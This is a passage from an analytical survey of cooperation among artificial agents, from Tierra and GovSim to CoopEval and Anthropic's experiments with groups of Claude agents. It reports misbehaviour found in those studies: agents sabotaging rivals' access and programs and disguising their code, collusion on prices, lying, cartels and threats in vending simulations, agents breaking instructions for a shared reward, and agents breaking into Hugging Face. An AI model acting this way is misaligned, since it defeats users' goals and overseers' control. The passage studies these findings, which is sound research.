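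The first half of this account is fairly well supported, since cooperation in those conditions depended on the extra action. The second half relies on the researchers' interpretation of the snapshots, because they did not measure what persisting agents earn when no agent can copy.

A more basic problem is that the two "populations" are made up of the same kind of agent. Every agent has the same learning rule and the same three actions, and it belongs to the persisting population only while it persists. On its next turn it may copy, which puts it in the other population. The researchers defend this division by citing the parallel between populations and policies from the first section. But that parallel does not make a temporary choice a lasting association between unlike agents, and the clusters may be better described as a division of roles among similar agents.

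### Does merging drive complexity?

Barricelli argued, as Agüera y Arcas and others do today, that merging is a main source of complexity in living things and possibly in machines. This is a stronger claim than that programs can come to depend on each other. The best evidence for it comes from biology. Mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy from food, and chloroplasts, the parts that capture energy from light, descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside other cells, and they can no longer live outside them.

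Barricelli pointed out that n elements with only two possible states each can combine into 2ⁿ varieties, so ten elements allow 1,024. Merging can also make search faster. Suppose a useful program consists of two parts, each a particular string of ten binary digits. Finding both at once by random guessing takes about a million attempts on average. If each part can survive and spread on its own, finding them separately takes about 2,000 attempts, after which the two parts only have to combine.

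A merged entity can also pass on what it has gained. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, Agüera y Arcas describes the mathematician John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which reads a string of instructions, copies the string and builds a duplicate of itself. If the machine picks up a useful new stretch of instructions, it will copy that stretch along with the rest.

Merging shortens the search only if each part is already useful by itself. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion could already live and reproduce, whereas half of a copying procedure usually copies nothing. This may be why merging contributed so little to finding the first self-copiers in BFF. Knierim and colleagues still think that biology makes powerful use of recombination, but they no longer consider their soup a good model of it.

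In a new experiment, Ashford and colleagues simulated short strands of the four DNA letters, with 50 runs under each of two sets of rules. When strands could only grow at one end, repeated sequences of six to eight letters rarely became common. When strands could also pair up, merge where they overlapped and split in two, such sequences became common in many runs. Because these strands reproduce by splitting, the second set of rules added reproduction as well as merging, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of merging.

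Symbiogenesis, in the strict sense used in the second section, is hard to find in these experiments. Barricelli's numbers don't meet the standard because they could not multiply separately from the start. Turney's patterns meet it, but only because the program fused them. Tierra's social programs came closest without built-in fusion, but each still produced its own offspring.

Parasites, however, arose in both Barricelli's system and Tierra without anyone building them in. In Tierra they appeared before the social programs, whose dependence on each other then gave new parasites something else to exploit. Parasites can push hosts to develop new defences, so their appearance doesn't refute the case for merging, but it suggests that an arms race can produce new behaviour without a merger, as it did in hide-and-seek.

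Interaction does not reliably increase complexity. The smallest self-copying program in Tierra had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the 80-instruction ancestor. Programs of more than 23,000 instructions also appeared, but the Messenger reports that larger types quickly went extinct. A shorter program often has the advantage when the number of copies is the only measure of success. Barricelli's patterns, by contrast, got better at TacTix because skill at the game decided which of them reproduced.

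These findings are also hard to apply to learning agents, because nothing in Tierra learned. Immunity arose only because some of a host's descendants happened to differ. Capable learners can change their behaviour, which makes lasting parasitism less likely. It also makes lasting dependence less likely, because a learner that loses its partner may be able to relearn what the partner used to do.

The term "symbiosis" may reflect the observer's choice of words more than how the programs behave. Barricelli applied it to a rule for copying numbers, and Mangold and colleagues applied it to agents that differ only in their latest action. Ashford and colleagues similarly complain that many optimisation methods have "symbiotic" in their names even though the designer imposes the partnership from the start. A separation test for learning agents could look for a skill that an agent lost while a partner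 supplied it, and time how long the agent takes to recover it, if it ever does. Neither Leibo and colleagues nor Mangold and colleagues tried this.

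## Language models that talk, trade and share resources

Most of the agents in earlier sections started with random weights or arbitrary estimates, so those that ended up cooperating had learned through play that it increased their reward. Language models are first trained on a huge amount of human writing, which includes many explanations of the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat. After that, they adapt mostly in context, unless researchers train them against each other. When two language models cooperate, they may have learned to do so during the game, or they may be drawing on their training text.

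An experiment could test whether models work from the payoffs or reproduce the usual advice about the game. Suppose two models cooperate steadily in the game from the first section, with a 90 per cent chance of another round. The experimenter could keep the familiar description but cut that chance to 30 per cent, at which cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Models that work from the payoffs should then begin to defect, while models that reproduce the advice should keep cooperating. A model that works from the payoffs should also play the same way when the game is reworded as a decision about irrigation, and should cope with a game that has similar incentives but that few people have written about. The strictest test would hide the payoffs, so that a model could learn them only from its results, as a Q-learner does.

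*Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure versus contextual framing* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) tested three language models, all now very old, on several games with different payoffs. It presented each game with different stories, from diplomacy to friendship. GPT-3.5 responded mainly to the story, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to both the story and the payoffs.

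### Two copies of Claude

The simplest way to pair two language models is to let them talk without giving them a game to play. Anthropic connected two instances of its Claude Opus 4 model and gave them little more than a line such as "You have complete freedom". It described the results in May 2025 in the model's system card, a safety report published with the model.

In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely before moving into spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 conversations of 30 turns, about 96 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. In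 *Claude Finds God*, an Asterisk interview with two Anthropic researchers, one recalls noticing at once that all the conversations followed nearly the same path.

Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after thanking each other and before the conversation turned spiritual. Even in automated tests that gave Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it reached the state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions.

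One explanation, from Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), is that the conversation amplifies a small bias. The blog compares this to an image generator repeatedly copying its own pictures until they become caricatures. If each reply were 10 per cent warmer than the last message, thirty replies would multiply the warmth by about 17. This fits the gradual drift and the tamer endings after seven turns, but does not explain why the bias is towards spirituality.

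*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises a different account by the blogger Nostalgebraist, in which training teaches a model to play an "assistant", a character its developers never fully defined. With no human to assist, the model may fall back on whatever its training reinforced most strongly. This could explain the direction of the drift, although the account would fit almost any end state.

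Part of the effect may not require a second copy. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes single models that reported experience in the first person after researchers prompted them to keep attending to their own processing. Two copies of Claude with nothing else to discuss are likely to do something similar. Each of these explanations probably accounts for part of the pattern.

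Anthropic also showed Opus 4 the transcripts and asked it to interpret them. It described them as showing positive, joyous states, if any experience was involved. But Opus 4 had also written the transcripts, so its interpretation is weak evidence about what caused them.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic compared several generations of Claude in the same kind of test, with 200 conversations per model:

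| Model | Characteristic ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

Anthropic counted no more bliss endings from the 4.5 generation onwards. So a conversation between two capable copies of a model doesn't have to end that way, and the ending depends on how the developer trained the model.

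*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gives a different account of when the pattern ended. In its 60-message conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still went through the phases of the bliss state, as did models from three other companies. The two groups of researchers used different set-ups and different ways of recognising the state, so they may partly disagree about what counts as bliss. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the models safety tests. The models gave more safe responses after a conversation than without one, and the most after conversations that had reached bliss.

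Models other than Claude also end up in characteristic states, including on topics that aren't spiritual. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns, converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, and compared the final replies. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies clustered in a region of their own. The distance to the nearest other model's region was greater than the spread within the cluster. The pattern was the same when the models had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku changed little and moved its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

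This fits Ashby's prediction that coupled systems settle down, but gives less support to Turing's hope that conversation would sharpen machines' wits. According to Anthropic, some Claude pairs invented a small task to do together at first, but this structure faded within a few turns. The warmth between the copies isn't cooperation by the definition in the first section, because neither copy had anything to lose by being kind.

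### Shared fish and inherited advice

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource that they can use up. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, and the agents then discuss the situation. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the 100-tonne limit.

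Together, the agents can catch 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 tonnes each. If each takes 12, the stock falls from 100 tonnes to 40 in the first month and recovers only to 80. In the second month it falls to 20 and recovers to 40. The agents want 60 tonnes in the third month, so overfishing by a fifth empties the lake in three months.

Most of the 15 models Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the shared resource. Only the most capable ones sustained it, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents took more when they could not talk to each other, and the models did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects, so the problem seems to have been partly incompetence and not just greed. The successful GovSim groups sustained their resource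 through restraint, whereas the apple stock described in an earlier section recovered because the agents spent so much time removing each other. The models may have learned this restraint from texts about overfishing, many of which were almost certainly in their training data.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether cooperation changed over generations. Their agents played a donor game, in which a donor gives up part of its resources and a partner receives twice that amount. The donor saw some information about how the partner had treated others. After each generation, the richest half of the agents survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. The models' weights stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from selection and the written strategies.

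Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations and ended up with far more resources than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. When agents could spend resources to punish others, only the Claude groups benefited. Results varied considerably between runs of the same model, depending on the strategies the first generation happened to produce.

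Generosity grew under selection, which is better evidence that the agents discovered cooperation than if they had cooperated from the first round. The agents still chose among strategies that their training text may have suggested, much as selection in Tierra could act only on variants that copying errors produced. Each group also consisted of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show how the generous Claude agents would have done among stingier agents.

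### CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models play four social dilemmas against each other in every combination, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without.

Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the third, a trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, each gets that amount. If not, the player who named the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. Naming $4 against $5 therefore earns $6, while matching the $5 earns only $5, so each player has a reason to undercut the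 other. The same reasoning applies at $4 and $3, until both name $2.

When the models played a single round, the newer ones nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time except in the public goods game, where it mostly kept its money. Tewolde and colleagues had instructed every model to maximise its own points, and in a single round defection is the correct way to do that. The result therefore shows how consistently the models follow a selfish instruction, but it is little evidence of whether newer models would act more selfishly without one. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was better and still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable", so its cooperation was not necessarily a sign of kindness.

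Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and see each other's recent moves.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see a new partner's recent record. A fuller version also includes the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** A player can hand its decision to a mediator with a published plan. A good plan for two players is to cooperate if both have delegated and defect otherwise, so that an agent can delegate without risking exploitation.
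- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract can remove a dilemma. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players agree that a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, cooperating earns 2 whatever the partner does, and defecting earns 1. The models had to propose such contracts and mediators themselves and then vote on which to use.

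The next table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earned the most.

| Rule | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
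| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, the fuller reputation system, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theory could not predict these differences.

Without an added rule, selection drove out the more cooperative models, but under repetition, mediation or contracts it drove out those that handled the rule badly. Contracts and mediation need someone to enforce the payments or carry out the published plan, much like the referee in Tsetlin's voting game. Repetition's score after selection is the most impressive because it needs no such third party.

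Reputation worked badly because the models barely rewarded a good record. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet, and they defected against 80 to 100 per cent of partners that had just defected. An agent that expects this has little reason to protect its reputation. Reputation worked slightly worse when the models also had information about the partner's earlier partners.

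### Do more capable models cooperate less?

Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, that found less cooperation among reasoning models, but their own results suggest that reasoning before answering is not the decisive factor. Gemini 3 Flash defected in single rounds with or without reasoning. The two versions also earned similar payoffs when games were repeated (0.63 with reasoning, 0.65 without) and under mediation (0.87 with, 0.85 without). Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models, which would blur the distinction.

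The weaker models had more trouble cooperating when it was in their interest. GPT-4o earned only 0.24 under mediation because it often failed to delegate, and Qwen3-30B earned 0.58. Similarly, only the most capable models of the time managed to share the lake in GovSim. Greater capability therefore seems to make models better at responding to incentives, so they defect more in a single round and cooperate more under suitable rules. This applies to models instructed to be selfish, and models without such instructions might behave differently.

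CoopEval also offers some evidence on whether the models cooperate from memory or by reasoning. They did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or over-represented in the training text. In the traveller's dilemma, which the researchers believe nobody had tried on AI agents before, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, even when the game was repeated. The models may know the standard advice for the prisoner's dilemma, never to defect first, but not apply it elsewhere, or the traveller's dilemma may simply be harder because it has more actions and needs more steps of reasoning.

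The researchers also varied the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9, but this made no difference to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model that calculated perfectly need not have changed its behaviour either, because every value tried was above the threshold for these payoffs, which by the formula in the first section is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. The result therefore doesn't show that the models relied on recall. Under reputation, the models cooperated slightly more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what careful calculation would produce.

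Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the models' written reasoning, and most of the justifications for cooperating referred to the agent's own payoff or to equilibrium. A model may write this because it has worked out the incentives or because textbooks explain the game in the same terms, and the written reasoning doesn't show which.

### Conventions that nobody set

Arbitrary conventions are harder to recall, because no text could tell an agent which one its group will adopt. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired agents at random and asked each to pick a name from a short list. Both gained points if they chose the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and could not see the rest of the group.

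The groups nevertheless settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others, even where an agent with no history showed no preference between them, so part of this bias came from the interaction. A large enough minority that always used a different name could also convert the whole group. The agents discovered the convention during the game, although they may already have known the rule "repeat what worked". The game posed no social dilemma because matching benefited both players, as in the simpler game that Claus and Boutilier gave their learners.

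In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied agents that do not even earn points. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions. The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it everyone else's current opinion and asks it to choose again. The agents have no memory and are not told to agree.

Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. For almost all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion approximately followed

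P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of the agents hold the first opinion, so that m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, an agent chooses that opinion with a probability of 55 per cent, and the majority tends to shrink. If β is 1, the probability is 60 per cent and the majority stays about the same. If β is 3, it is 77 per cent and the majority grows. A group therefore moves towards agreement only if β is above 1.

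Complete agreement requires more than that. In a unanimous group, each agent still has a small chance of switching, roughly e^(−2β). With N agents, the expected number of dissenters is below one only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

Most models followed the majority less strongly in larger groups, so each had a group size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In groups of 1,000, the largest they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed the majority much more strongly than agreement required. A group of 150 Llama agents, repeatedly divided by opinion, split into smaller groups until these were small enough to agree.

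More capable models generally had higher limits, and De Marzo and colleagues compare this with the relation between brain structure and group size in primates. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers a less social interpretation. In its reanalysis, agents recognise a strong majority at any group size but have more trouble detecting a slight one in a longer list. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major differences between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, which is some evidence against this interpretation. However, an agent that can count when asked may not do so when it only has to pick an opinion.

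The study appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026. De Marzo describes the result as "a basic ingredient" and not proof that agents can work together on complex tasks (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). It isn't evidence of learning either, because agents without memory that respond to a list of opinions follow a fixed policy, and the group changes only because the list changes.

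The models in that study are also old. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) tested newer ones and found large differences between them. Most of the open models reached consensus less often than people do, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed majorities more strictly and could use limited communication.

De Marzo also warned that individually well-behaved agents could settle into harmful collective behaviour through conformity alone. His experiment could not test this, because neither opinion was better than the other. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026) found that pairs of models that worked together repeatedly often began to break their instructions for a shared reward.

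## Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published on 13 August 2026, describes groups of Claude agents that searched for software flaws, built games, sold goods and fought over a shared server. Unlike De Marzo's agents, these agents had tasks to do, and acting alike could spoil their work. The source is a research post without a formal paper or published code, and it covers some of the results in a single sentence.

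### A joint search for software flaws

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent could run programs on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also used its standard method, in which each agent searches an assigned part of the code and does not communicate with the others.

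With Claude Mythos Preview, the results were as follows (a token is a word or part of a word that the model processes):

| | Flaws found | Tokens used | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 agents with a forum | 266 | 27 million | about 102,000 |
| Separate agents | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |

The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but the two methods did not search the same code. The separate agents had to concentrate on the core directories of each project, while the group could look wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside those directories. Counting only the flaws inside them, about 133, the group used about 203,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this basis. By the rounded figures, the group still used fewer tokens per flaw, but the separate agents found only 21 flaws,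 too few to give a precise rate.

Much of the group's advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to search. To find out what the forum contributed, Anthropic would have needed a third set of agents with the same freedom but no way to communicate.

The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, and Anthropic calls them largely complementary. That description is generous for Mythos Preview, because the group found more than half of the separate agents' 21 flaws, and the other nine added little to the group's 266. The description fits Claude Opus 4.8 better. According to a LessWrong post, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, the Opus 4.8 group found 41 flaws and the separate agents found 14, with three in common.

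The agents in the group built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, although nobody had assigned them specialities. The foragers had similarly specialised in different shrubs, but the Claude agents did so within one run and without any change to their weights. Their problem was also easier because it involved no social dilemma. An agent that missed a flaw did not damage anyone else's work, and helping the others took little effort.

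### Building a game together

Agents on a large software project depend on each other, because one agent's change can break another's code. Anthropic therefore had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based fantasy game. Anthropic tried five models and three sets of instructions. The first set just told the agents to form teams, the second listed the teams to form, and the third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

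All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and speeds unsuited to people. The instructions made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, argues that the chief executive failed because it was only a role described in a prompt, without the power to cancel another agent's work or control a budget. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not test a chief executive with such powers.

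The models differed more in how they worked together, which Anthropic measured in two ways. The first was the proportion of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that got merged into the main version. The second was code sharing. For each of an agent's files, Anthropic calculated the proportion that other agents wrote. It then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written a larger proportion.

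Suppose an agent wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another. The agent's code sharing is 0.1 for the first file and 0.9 for the second. The plain average is 0.5, but the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The weights prevent an agent from looking collaborative just because it made a small edit to someone else's file. An agent that wrote half of each file would score 0.5.

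Merge rate or code sharing alone can give a misleading picture of collaboration. Agents based on the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes and abandoned them. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. They had mostly learned to avoid interfering with each other, which could be mistaken for collaboration based on merged changes alone. Only Sonnet 5 agents had both a high merge rate and a fairly high level of code sharing.

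### Private facts and unreliable witnesses

Two further experiments tested how agents use information from others. In the first, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which property to buy, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. For example, all four might know that a house is cheap and well situated, but only one might know that its foundations are failing.

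Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could evidently judge the evidence. In groups, however, agents kept decisive facts to themselves or did not press them once the others agreed. Groups of people make the same mistake. These results give little support to Turing's prediction that machines would sharpen their wits by conversing, although the strongest model came much closer to fulfilling it.

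In the second experiment, one agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent received no warning that any might be unreliable. It could find the liar only by noticing contradictions. When the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy on routes fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. The scouts were simple scripts, so the experiment tested one agent's judgement, not how agents adapt to each other.

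Anthropic points out that the two experiments require opposite corrections. An agent that trusts others less resists the liar better, but it is also more likely to dismiss the one colleague who knows about the foundations.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In one experiment, Anthropic assigned three copies of the same model to one backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. It told each agent to rewrite the backend in a different programming language and did not mention the other two agents. Each run lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

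All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They blocked each other's access, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code, and the attacks became more aggressive as the run went on. The agents had some reason to be suspicious, because their work kept disappearing, but each was causing its rivals the same trouble.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: force, where one agent shut the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all three agreed on a resolution; and runs that did not settle in time. Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or did not settle, whereas 98 per cent of Mythos 5 runs, about 118 of 120, ended in a truce.

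In many of the truces, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

The 98 per cent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because Anthropic also counted as truces some runs in which one agent won by force and only later gave the others their access back. The newer models generally settled conflicts faster, but they could also take forceful action faster. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating. According to the LessWrong post, Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, ahead of Mythos Preview, so the ranking did not simply follow capability.

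Anthropic suspects that to reach a truce, an agent must consider how the others will react to what it does and be willing to stop and consult a person when its instructions lead to a conflict. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' reactions. Being willing to stop and consult a person is hard to combine with the independence that makes an agent useful.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by proposing a contest in which each would submit a version in its own language and the fastest version would win. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, noted privately that it would probably win and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The other two lost and gave up their assigned tasks.

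In this agreement, the agents decided which two of the three users to disappoint, using a test that one agent had chosen because it favoured its side. That is a better objection than the one in the commentary on the truces, which is that the agreement served the agents and failed two users. At least two users had to be disappointed in any case, since the backend could not be in three languages at once. In the truces where agents asked for a person, they left the decision to someone entitled to make it.

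The experiment provides little evidence about how often such conflicts occur, because Anthropic deliberately created the conflict and gave the agents enough control over the server to attack each other. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but does not describe the case.

### Matching prices and joint defection

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a market where they all bought the same product at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

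Such an agreement is harder to sustain than one between two sellers. Suppose n sellers charge the same high price and share the customers equally, so that each earns 1/n of the total profit. If one of them undercuts the rest by a penny, it can take nearly the whole profit for a round, after which the others might cut their prices to cost and leave no profit for anyone. By the formula in the first section, the agreement is stable only if

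δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)/(1 − 0) = 1 − 1/n.

The discount factor has to be at least 0.67 with three sellers and 0.875 with eight. An agent has more to gain from cheating in a larger group because its honest share is smaller.

When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny using a public board that listed them. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, which would agree with the earlier experiments in which pricing programs kept prices high without exchanging messages. But equal prices are weak evidence of collusion, much weaker than the agreed minimum prices, because sellers competing as hard as they can also end up charging the same price, very close to the wholesale price. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how far the agents' prices were above cost, which Anthropic does not report for these runs.

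In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. Anthropic does not give the payoffs or the number of rounds, so it is hard to tell why they defected when they did. If they knew which round was last, they may have reasoned backwards from it.

### Copies that act alike

Anthropic proposes a common cause for several of these results. Two agents can differ only in the model they run on, the software around it and the information in their context. If all three are nearly the same, the agents tend to make the same choice, even with thousands of alternatives.

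The simplest examples of agents making the same choices don't involve strategy. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch (a working copy of the code) the same name. Agents in a writing workshop repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although they could write about anything. When a group had to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned each other.

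When agents are similar, they can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 5 per cent chance of making a bad decision. If they decide independently, one or two will go wrong on average, and the rest can carry on or repair the damage. If they always decide alike, the average number of mistakes is the same, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 30 fail together.

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and could not communicate directly. They started programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

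The agents' similarity explains the branch names well. It explains the overloaded system less well, because quite different agents would also have had a reason to ask more often than their rivals. It also explains less about collusion on prices, which benefits sellers of any kind. Similarity makes the agents likely to make the same choice, but it does not explain why they defected in the prisoner's dilemma, since copies that always choose alike could just as well all cooperate.

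Every agent in these experiments was a Claude model, and each group that Anthropic compared consisted of copies of a single model. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments with mixed groups to separate the effects of similarity from those of incentives. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to be more varied, with different histories and different developers.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, distinguishes two ways in which the same misconduct could appear in many agents. It could spread from one to another through messages, or something in a shared environment could set off the same reaction in all of them. The branch names resemble the second, since the agents had only just started and had little to learn from each other. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, because a copy may share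 the fault it is supposed to detect. (He relates this to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which the next section describes.)

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on common rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and their inclination to cooperate. Communication can also harm everyone else, as it did when the pricing agents used their private channel to agree on higher prices.

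### What training changed

The agents in these experiments adapted only in context, and the runs whose length Anthropic reports lasted no more than about half a day. The weights stayed fixed, so an agent that apologised at the end of one run would start the next with the same tendency to attack. Lasting change has to come from training, and a different set of tests gives some evidence of what training can do.

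Vending-Bench, a simulation run by the AI testing company Andon Labs, has a model manage a vending machine for a simulated year and try to end with as much money as possible. AI Engineer explains that in the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, each agent has its own machine and can undercut its rivals or make deals with them. Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in Arena with models from other companies.

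Anderson writes that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in the Arena after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents, and that this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed the training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 confirms only part of this. It says that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to misconduct, including dishonesty, and that Anthropic therefore left this training out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then found no clear cases of the earlier misconduct. But this passage concerns Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a single business, and does not mention the Arena or cartels.

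Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still formed cartels, though less often than earlier models, and no longer showed the deception or attempts to gain power seen in those models. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model, Claude Fable 5, as a step back towards the earlier conduct.

So the training probably made Claude more dishonest, but there is less reason to think that it caused the cartels. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 may also differ in other ways, so a proper test would compare two versions of one model that differed only in this training. Models that Anthropic did not train propose cartels too. In a later Arena contest, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed,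 and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to undercut every rival that kept to the agreement, much like the agent in the first section that gets 5 points by defecting against a cooperator. Sol still did not win, since Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

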